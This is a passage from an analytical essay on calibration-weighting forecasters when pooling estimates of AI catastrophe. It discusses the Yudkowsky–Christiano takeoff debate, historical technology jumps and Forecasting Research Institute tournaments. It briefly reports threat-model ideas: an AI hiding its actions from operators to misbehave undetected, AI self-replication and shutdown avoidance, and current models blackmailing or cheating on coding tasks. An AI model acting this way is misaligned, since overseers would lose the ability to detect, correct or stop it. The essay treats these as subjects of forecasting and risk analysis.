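No group does best on every type of question, so the weights would depend heavily on which seed questions the organisers chose. In the table below, "measured" means someone compared the groups or methods on resolved questions. "Inferred" means the likely winner follows from forecasts and outcomes, but nobody has scored the groups against each other on that type of question.

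| Type of seed question | Who would probably gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmark scores up to three years ahead | Domain experts over superforecasters | Measured, but on only four related outcomes, with forecasts from 2022 |
| AI benchmark scores one year ahead | Trend extrapolators who use the recent, faster trend | Inferred from AI Digest's survey and from Todd's and Cotra's misses |
| Revenue of AI companies | People who expect growth to exceed the usual extrapolations | Inferred from medians that were too low in 2025 and 2026 |
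| Famous open problems in mathematics | The few individuals who expected very fast progress | Inferred; the misses by researchers and LEAP panelists are measured |
| Length of tasks that AI completes in real workplaces | People who doubt that benchmark gains carry over to messy work | Inferred from Naam's comparison |
| Cost and spread of a new technology | Superforecasters over domain experts | Measured for hydrogen and carbon capture; inferred for AI |
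| Slow-moving quantities and rare events | Simple no-change and trend rules over individual forecasters | Measured in the 2022 tournament |
| World events and economic data over the next few months | Top human forecasters and the best AI systems, about equally | Measured on ForecastBench, with old human forecasts, and by Metaculus |
| AI milestones after spring 2026 | Superforecasters if progress is fast, experts if it is slower | Inferred from LEAP forecasts that have mostly not resolved |

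## The objection from experts who expect sudden jumps

Risk theorists aren't the likely winners on any type of question in that table, and many of them would blame the questions. Seed questions have to resolve within a few years, so most of them cover periods when AI improves along its usual trends. The theorists' high estimates depend on what happens when a trend breaks. A steady stretch of AI progress may not show who understands a sudden jump, just as ten dry years can't show which of two hydrologists better understands a once-a-century flood.

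### Why a small improvement could have a large effect

Much of the theorists' case appears in a September 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI's effects to build up gradually. In an earlier essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone.

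One of Yudkowsky's analogies is a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If the factor is 0.999, the number of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A plot of the factor itself would be a smooth line, with nothing unusual at 1. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold.

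His other main example is human evolution. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times as large. It accepts that METR's measurements of AI have followed a fairly smooth curve, but argues that a smooth curve can't rule out a threshold. It also concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

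A small gain in ability could also change what an AI has reason to do. Yudkowsky imagines one system that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators and another that can hide all of them, a difference of five percentage points on a benchmark. The first would behave well to avoid getting caught, while the second could misbehave undetected.

Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers want useful systems and will sell weaker versions first. If some system could improve itself explosively in a day, he would expect that another, built years earlier, could do it in a month. *Foom and Doom 1* (2025) answers that smooth progress needs a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove. Something other than a given ingredient may be holding AI back, but that can't be true of every ingredient.

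These arguments make it plausible that AI has a threshold, but they don't show that it does. The human example is the strongest because it concerns intelligence and actually happened, but it is a single case, and Christiano's explanation of it is reasonable.

### Experts who expect jumps at any time

Some theorists may think that AI progress is jumpy in general. Seed questions can test that view.

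Suppose a "jump expert" gives a 10% chance on each question that AI will land far above its trend, and a "trend expert" gives 1%. The organiser starts them with equal weights and updates those weights by the same Bayesian rule as in the 2022 tournament example. If 20 independent questions pass without a jump, the jump expert had given that result a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the trend expert had given it 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The jump expert's share of the weight falls from 50% to 12/(12 + 82), or about 13%.

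If one of the 20 questions produced a jump, the jump expert's share would be about 62%, and if two did, it would be 95%. With only 20 questions, the shares depend heavily on chance. Even if the trend expert is exactly right, there is an 18% chance of at least one jump, and if the jump expert is right, there is a 12% chance of none.

The evidence is weaker when the questions depend on one another. A new training method could raise scores on every benchmark at once, and if nobody invents it, all the scores stay on trend. Twenty questions might then contain only four separate chances, or even one, for a jump to occur.

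| Separate chances for a jump | Jump expert's weight if none occurs | Jump expert's weight if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 62% |
| 4 | 41% | 88% |
| 1 | 48% | 91% |

In the bottom row, a record without jumps barely reduces the weight due to the expert who expects them. The correct weight is 48%, but an organiser who treated the 20 questions as independent would cut the expert's weight to 13%.

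### How the Classical Model would score a jump

The calculation above rewards an expert for the probability they gave to a jump. The Classical Model scores ranges instead, and is less favorable to experts who expect jumps.

Suppose each of the 20 questions asks how long a task AI can complete, in hours, and the background range is 0 to 100. The trend expert always gives 10, 20 and 30 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The jump expert gives the same 5% and 50% quantiles but puts the 95% quantile at 90, because someone who sees a 10% chance of a jump has to extend the range to include the values a jump would produce. The trend expert's informativeness is 1.19 and the jump expert's is 0.41.

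Suppose that one true value falls below 10, nine fall between 10 and 20, nine between 20 and 30, and one above 30. This is the split that the trend expert's quantiles imply, so the trend expert gets a perfect 1 for statistical accuracy. None of the true values fall in the jump expert's highest bin, and the jump expert scores 0.55. Multiplying accuracy by informativeness gives the jump expert 16% of the weight.

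The weights would be the same whether the one value above 30 hours was 31 or 80, because the formula ignores how far outside the range a value falls. This is true even though the jump expert had warned of a jump to 80 hours and the trend expert had nearly ruled one out.

The test can also miss small probabilities of a jump, so the theorists' complaint about it is justified on this point. An expert who gives a jump a 4% chance can still put their 95% quantile near the trend, because the jump fits inside the top 5%. Their answers would look much like those of an expert who gives it a 0.1% chance. Organisers could ask for a 99% quantile too, but they would need hundreds of questions to check it.

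### Experts who expect a single threshold

Other theorists expect a jump only once AI passes some level of capability. Below that level, they may make the same forecasts as everyone else. Yudkowsky said in the debate that his more confident claims concerned what happens late, after AI has left "the metaphorical atmosphere" and the turbulence has subsided. Christiano complained that this view predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand".

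They used the future of Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, as a test case. Christiano suggested that its value might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. A range that wide would probably contain the true value, but it would score very low on informativeness.

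In a later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, described the problem by imagining two worlds. One has an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people without needing enormous computing power, and the other doesn't. AI research could look the same in both worlds until somebody finds the algorithm.

If two experts give the same probabilities to every seed question, the results can't shift weight from one to the other. A threshold theorist who starts with 50% of the weight will still have 50%, however many questions are asked. In practice, their answers will differ a little for other reasons, such as how closely each follows the industry, and the Classical Model will turn those differences into weights. These could favour the theorist. The *AI 2027* forecasters, for instance, extend trends skilfully and also expect a rapid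 jump later on. A good score on the trends would give them more influence over the pooled estimate of catastrophe, even though no seed question had tested their prediction of a jump.

A threshold theory becomes testable if its supporters attach dates to it. Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance each year that AI will cross the threshold, and a rival says no threshold exists. After five years without a crossing, the first expert's weight falls only from 50% to 44%, but such small changes add up over decades.

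### What olympiad gold settled

Christiano and Yudkowsky did give different probabilities on one question, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records his forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

Christiano calculated in advance that a gold would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, because Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and he had given it 8%. If they had started with equal weights, Yudkowsky would then have 67% of their combined weight. Without a gold, Christiano would have had only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

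In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, with two exams of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, which meant Yudkowsky had won. A forecast of 16% was also far better than the 2.3% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament.

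But the result is weak evidence about sudden jumps, and Christiano gave most of the reasons before the result came in. There was almost no trend in olympiad performance to extrapolate. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, and Christiano expects steady progress mainly in crowded fields. Both forecasters had spent a few hours thinking about a subject that neither had studied closely. When a reader objected that doubling anyone's weight on this basis was far too much, and suggested multiplying it by 1.05 instead, Christiano largely agreed and moved the figure to a footnote.

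Another reader thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. If so, Yudkowsky's forecast wasn't distinctive to people who expect jumps, and Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet. An AI system had also reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before gold, which fits a gradual view fairly well.

Christiano wrote that gold might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a very abrupt one, from 30% to 50%. That is consistent with barely changing the weights, because people can learn a lot about AI from an event without concluding that whoever gave it the higher probability has the better theory.

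One bet could settle little, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding more. They looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make some surprising predictions too, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve, in Christiano's phrase, "before the end of days".

### How often technologies have jumped

If past technologies jumped often, we could reasonably expect AI to do the same, even without a theory of thresholds. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports on 37 technological trends that AI Impacts examined. Ten events each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, judged by the earlier trend. Five more brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 events departed from trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for these departures to count as remarkable.

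Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half as effective as TNT by weight to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. They also relied on a real threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete on this route until their range reached about 1,600 miles, so all the gains in speed showed up at once. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles, and notes that someone watching the trends in rocket speed could have predicted that jump. Forecasters can sometimes predict jumps caused by thresholds, but they have to know where the threshold is, and nobody knows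 that for AI.

AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but this probably overstates how common such jumps are, because it mostly studied cases that someone had suggested for looking discontinuous. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere considered 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. He assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of these as large and robust, which would be four in 50. A commenter who described how AI Impacts had selected its cases replied that even this might be too high.

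If each of the 50 technologies had a century of history, four large jumps in 5,000 technology-years would be a rate of 0.08% a year. At that rate, a set of 20 one-year seed questions would have less than a 2% chance of including even one such jump. The theorists are right that a typical test would miss these events, but the low rate is also evidence against expecting jumps this large on a tenth of all questions.

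The figures also depend on what people measure and what trend they assume. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was much faster than a ship for a short message, but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing steadily, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was already accelerating, as the data suggest. It was also a commercial failure, so a large jump in a measurement may have little effect on the world. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the analysis involved many judgments.

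The same problem arises in AI, where Christiano and colleagues disagreed about whether AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was a jump at all. Christiano's explanation was that very little money had gone into Go programs before a large laboratory took an interest. Yudkowsky thinks technology often advances this way, in neglected parts of big fields, and that the first truly dangerous AI could come from one.

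### Whether an untested view has earned any weight

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no testable predictions. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones, though they don't demand proof from an existing superintelligence. They also doubt there will be a sharp line between AI too weak to be dangerous and AI too strong to control. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage in which people can find and fix problems. The three have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help destroy the world, but this doesn't invalidate their point about testing.

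The blogger Jotto999 makes a related complaint in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). A pundit who always warns of a recession, but says nobody can know when, can claim credit after every fall in the market. Jotto999 thinks a forecaster who wants credit should register enough unambiguous predictions in advance, with probabilities, to rule out luck. Christiano's position in the debate was milder. He accepted that the real disagreement might have no consequences anyone could observe beforehand, but said that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim events had proved him right.

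Barnett and colleagues also object to the theorists' "long chains of abstract reasoning". If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier steps are right, the whole argument has a 33% chance of being right. With ten steps, the chance is 11%. This counts against very high estimates that rest on a single chain, but a catastrophe could happen in several ways. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he sketches one scenario, people assume his whole view depends on it and think they have refuted him by finding a weak step.

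The evidence that such arguments have a poor record consists mostly of individual misses. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily they could be made to behave in a friendly way. Ben Garfinkel went through old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and concluded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's record was worse than Garfinkel had realised. He later acknowledged that the post hadn't explained how he chose his examples, which makes it hard to know how representative they are.

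Gradualists have made wrong predictions too. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would develop gradually over decades, like earlier economic revolutions. Yudkowsky says that AI progress from 2015 to 2020 contradicted Hanson's view even more than he himself had expected, and he counts that as his own error.

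Theorists have a reasonable answer to the charge that their view can't be tested. One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so its absence today would be expected whether or not the theory is right. That reply defends the theory against refutation but isn't evidence for it. Theorists can also make the same charge against people who expect gradual progress. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that after any breakthrough, somebody can find a measure on which progress was a straight line all along.

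Yudkowsky has also said what would count against him. In the 2021 debate, he agreed that if AI clearly caused the world economy to grow by 10% in a year, Christiano would look much more likely to be right. He later named three outcomes he thought more likely under Christiano's view than his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, world output doubling within four years, and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. When Christiano described an AI industry with trillions of dollars in investment and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July 2026, so AI has moved towards the industry Christiano described but is still far from it.

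Yudkowsky also counts smaller events as evidence for or against each view. In his later exchanges with Christiano that autumn, he called one result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. He thought another, about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view if it held up.

However, nearly all of this evidence concerns how suddenly AI will advance, while the panel's target question is whether it will cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these as separate questions. They write in their supplement that takeoff speed makes no difference to the outcome, and in the debate Yudkowsky responded to several gradual scenarios by saying that everyone still dies. He could concede every point about speed to Christiano without changing his estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

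Evidence about the motives of AI systems would bear on that estimate more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of misbehaviour by current models, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, and say they would expect such behaviour if AI has "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues consider the same six rare and distinctly human. Neither side had predicted how often such misbehaviour would occur if its view was right, so an organiser cannot yet score either of them on it.

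## Whether short-run accuracy says anything about long-run risk

Even if both sides made predictions that organisers could score, calibration weighting would work only if the people who answer the seed questions well were also better than the rest at judging the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Otherwise the weights would measure a real skill that is unrelated to the target question.

The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) suggested testing whether people who are well calibrated on short- and medium-term forecasts are also well calibrated on long-term ones. Nobody can test this for AI yet because the long-term forecasts haven't resolved, but there is some indirect evidence.

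### Accuracy and risk estimates in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100. It reports that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. It also divided participants into quartiles by accuracy, compared each quartile's median risk estimates, and found that accuracy was not consistently associated with any particular position on long-term risk.

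The comparison by quartile is fairly imprecise. If it included all 169 participants, each group had about 42 people, and the 95% interval for a group's median ran from roughly the 15th-lowest answer to the 28th-lowest. That range can be wide when people's answers differ by a factor of a hundred.

The correlations are more informative because they use data from every participant. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a correlation of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected. But a correlation that weak would hardly matter. Suppose a typical participant's estimate is ten times higher or lower than the average. With a correlation of 0.1, we would expect the estimate of someone whose accuracy was one standard deviation above the mean to differ from the average by a factor of only about 1.26.

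The true relationship could be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. Many of them also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. If one person gives a war a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, both look almost perfect when there is no war, even though the second thought war three times as likely. Only some of the questions were about AI, so the result is weak evidence about whether people who are good at forecasting AI have distinctive views on its risks.

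The result compares short-run accuracy with people's opinions about 2100, not with what will actually happen, so it doesn't show whether short-run skill carries over. That skill might carry over perfectly even if the most accurate people are split between high and low estimates. Either way, if accurate people are no more worried or sceptical than others, spreading the weight over many of them will leave the pool about where equal weighting would. Concentrating the weight on one or two of them could move the pool a long way, but the direction would depend on who happened to score highest.

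Reciprocal scores, which reward people for predicting one another's forecasts, did correlate with views on risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares how likely the best and worst fifths of scorers thought human extinction from any cause was by 2100. The best fifth of superforecasters gave 0.4% and the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who can predict others' views plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best.

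That may be true, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants say 1%, someone who makes this assumption will score well if they say 1% and badly if they say 30%, whichever forecast is right about extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how high others' forecasts would be, which fits this explanation.

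The pattern also did not appear in a survey about digital minds, meaning computer systems that might have experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) tested about 50 correlations between respondents' skill at predicting their peers' answers and the answers they gave themselves. Four were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who proposed this kind of scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, advise caution about it until it is shown to be useful, for example by predicting real outcomes.

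### Eight weeks looking for a better question

Perhaps ordinary seed questions are of little use for judging forecasts about 2100, but better ones would be more useful. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for better questions. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 people in the concerned group were all domain experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

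Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

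The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the lack of agreement. (One reader did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.)

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, because they wanted to see real demonstrations of what the theorists predicted. A no would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without becoming dangerous in this way.

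But the organisers calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants.

Calibration weighting based on ten ordinary seed questions could put 98% of the weight on the sceptics and lower the pool by nearly ten points. By comparison, one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks would bring the two sides only about one point closer. A defender could reply that seed questions are meant to show whom to trust, and can do so without revealing much about AI risk. But then the whole case for the weights depends on skill at seed questions carrying over to forecasts of AI risk.

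Several cruxes together would close more of the gap than one would. If 20 independent questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close 64% of the original gap. In practice, most of the other questions were weaker, and their answers would be correlated. For example, an AI that seeks power is also more likely to resist being shut down.

Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities didn't make strong cruxes, although these are the easiest subjects for an organiser to write seed questions about. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about AI safety research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

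The groups' longer-term forecasts help explain why capabilities mattered so little. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

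The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were quite close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable with 0.12% and 20%. But they suggest that much of the dispute is about timing. A sceptic who expects serious trouble in the 25th century and a theorist who expects it in the 2040s could agree about next year's benchmark scores.

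The study was small, and its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. It took place in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and somebody may have thought of better cruxes since. But the institute points out that no single question is likely to settle such a large disagreement, because if one could, the two sides would already disagree less.

### When rival camps score equally well

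Epoch AI reports how two groups of respondents to AI Digest's survey scored on the five benchmark questions for 2025. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected this later averaged 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The second group did slightly better, but chance could easily produce a difference this size (p = 0.39).

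The groups scored about the same even though their forecasts differed. People who expected advanced AI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath. Much faster or slower progress could have separated the groups' scores, but the progress in 2025 did not. The comparison is also between views on when advanced AI will arrive, not on how dangerous it will be, and most respondents saw a serious risk of disaster. It therefore can't show how accurate committed sceptics of that risk would have been.

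The tournament provides more direct evidence about risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. That is a reason to distrust very high estimates, but it applies equally to very low ones. People who think the danger begins only after AI passes some threshold would also be expected to produce this pattern.

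When two camps make the same short-run predictions, any difference in their weights can reflect only general forecasting skill or luck. Suppose a sceptic who puts the long-run risk at 0.12% and a worried expert who puts it at 20% are both perfectly calibrated on the seed questions and equally informative. Their calibration scores will still vary by chance, roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so in about one test in four, one of them will get more than four times the other's weight. In those cases, the pooled estimate will be either below 4.1% or above 16%, depending only on who was luckier.

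### What a weak signal would justify

Defenders of calibration weighting can reply that they want to reward general forecasting skill. Somebody who does well on seed questions may have habits that help with any uncertain subject, such as checking how often similar things have happened and noticing when the evidence is thin. One reader of the 2023 study suggested that the concerned group had to use long, complicated arguments because it was predicting a break with the past. Another reader thought this was probably right, but answered that such arguments about the future are usually wrong. This second reader thought that if such an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their predictive record, it probably isn't good enough to be an exception.

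The defenders are probably right that short-run accuracy is some evidence of skill at judging long-run risk, but the evidence is weak and justifies only a modest change in the weights. Suppose the sceptics did better on the seed questions, and an organiser would give them 98% of the weight if their skill carried over to the target question and 50% if it didn't. The organiser can average these two figures, weighting each by how likely that case is.

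| Chance that skill carries over | Weight on 0.12% | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 74% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 88% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 98% | 0.5% |

The Classical Model has no step where organisers can enter the figure in the first column. Using its weights without adjustment amounts to choosing the bottom row.

Short-run accuracy may also be useful for more than estimating risk by 2100, because good forecasts of the next few years could help governments make small changes before it is too late. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect the most valuable people in this field to be those who update well over short periods, rather than visionaries who see decades ahead. Seed questions are much closer to near-term forecasting than to estimating risk by 2100, so an organiser could weight a panel's near-term warnings by calibration and still report its estimates for 2100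 unweighted.

### How well accuracy lasts

Evidence from other subjects is scarce. A proper experiment would take at least ten years, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, and many old forecasts are too vague to score. Sometimes the data needed to check them no longer exist.

The available figures mostly show accuracy falling as forecasts look further ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38–39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more. But it also describes a set of 18 long-range predictions, 13 of which were right, so a lot depends on what people try to predict. Calibration weighting can still work when accuracy falls, because it only requires that the people who are more accurate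 than others on short-run questions are also more accurate on long-run ones.

The closest test of this question is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. The researchers could score the last of these forecasts in 2022.

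Their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well people separated events that happened from those that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Subject | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers | Others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Secession and border changes | Specialists and others | 0.86 | 0.75 |

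On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than others at five years, and their lead was larger at 25. This supports the defenders, though it compares specialists with others and doesn't follow individuals who scored well at five years. On borders, specialists had no significant advantage. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the causes are more regular for nuclear weapons. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for an AI catastrophe, so it is hard to say which case it resembles more.

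The results are also fragile. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers during the period. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to give probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so nearly two-thirds of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues themselves describe the questions as easy ones from "a placid period of history".

In 1997, forecasters also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This question is the closest to the AI problem, because it concerns a disaster with no recent precedent and the longest-range forecasts remain unresolved.

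| Time ahead | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But their forecasts for 50 and 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's, and Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more accurate doesn't help us estimate the long-run risk.

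Some of that agreement may come from bad arithmetic. A constant risk of 18% every 25 years compounds to about 55% over a century, not the 42% the other forecasters gave. The specialists' 11% compounds to about 37%, close to the 40% they gave. If the other forecasters had compounded their risks properly, the two groups would probably have disagreed about the century too, and the accuracy scores would have been more relevant.

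The specialists' better record on nuclear war also depends on there having been no nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average error score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, where lower is better. Until a rare disaster happens, whoever gave it the lowest probability has the best score. AI sceptics will likewise gain a slight advantage with each year that passes without a catastrophe, although someone who expects a 20% risk by 2100, spread evenly, also gives any single year about a 99.7% chance of being safe.

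Skill can also fail to carry over between subjects within a single year. AI Digest let respondents give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI reports that 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue did. An organiser would have judged these respondents slightly too cautious if the seed question was about SWE-Bench Verified, but badly overconfident if it was about revenue.

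Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI did so within months. Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

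### The questions due in 2030

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on existential risk, and whether they are the same people who did well over three years. The questions cover labour force participation in rich countries, American spending on computer research, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. Most questions from the 2023 study also resolve in 2030.

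One tournament question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, an organiser who started with equal weights would then give the experts nine times the weight of the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters would get only about 1.09 times the weight of the experts. Both groups thought the second result much more likely, so by either group's forecast the weights will probably stay nearly equal.

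The 2030 results could still strengthen the case for weighting if the same people keep doing well over longer periods. Even then, the institute has left open how much to trust their estimates for 2100. An organiser would have to decide how likely their skill is to carry over for another 70 years. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 20% to 80% cut the pooled risk from 8.2% to 2.4%.

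## How the choice of test questions can settle the dispute in advance

Skill is more likely to carry over from some test questions than from others. Someone who forecasts inflation well may forecast AI benchmarks badly, so an organiser can largely decide who gets the most weight by choosing the seed questions.

In an invented example, a generalist forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and a trend extrapolator puts it at 20%. Each gives ranges for ten questions about slow-moving world events and ten about AI benchmark scores and company revenue. Their ranges are equally informative. The four numbers under each expert's name are counts of the true values that fell in the lowest bin, the bin just below the median, the bin just above it and the highest bin.

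| Seed questions | Generalist | Extrapolator | Generalist's accuracy | Extrapolator's accuracy | Generalist's weight | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on world events | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.68 | 0.006 | 99% | 0.3% |
| Ten on AI | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.006 | 0.68 | 1% | 19.8% |
| All twenty | 0, 7, 8, 5 | 0, 7, 8, 5 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 50% | 10.1% |

The AI questions produce a pool almost seventy times as high as the world-event questions do, although neither expert has changed a single answer.

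The experts tie when all twenty questions are used. But true values exceeded each expert's ranges five times, when the expected number is one, so a 5% cut-off would exclude both. Hanea and Nane suggest equal weights when everyone on a panel is badly calibrated, which would also give 10.1% here.

Dropping a single question can break the tie. Suppose the organiser drops one AI question on which the true value was above the generalist's range but not the extrapolator's. The generalist's score rises to 0.054, and the extrapolator's falls to about 0.01. With a 5% cut-off, the generalist now gets all the weight, and the pooled estimate is 0.12%. If the organiser instead drops a world-event question that only the extrapolator missed, the pooled estimate is 20%.

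Real rankings also change with the subject of the questions, though rarely this neatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, but the specialists did better on AI questions.

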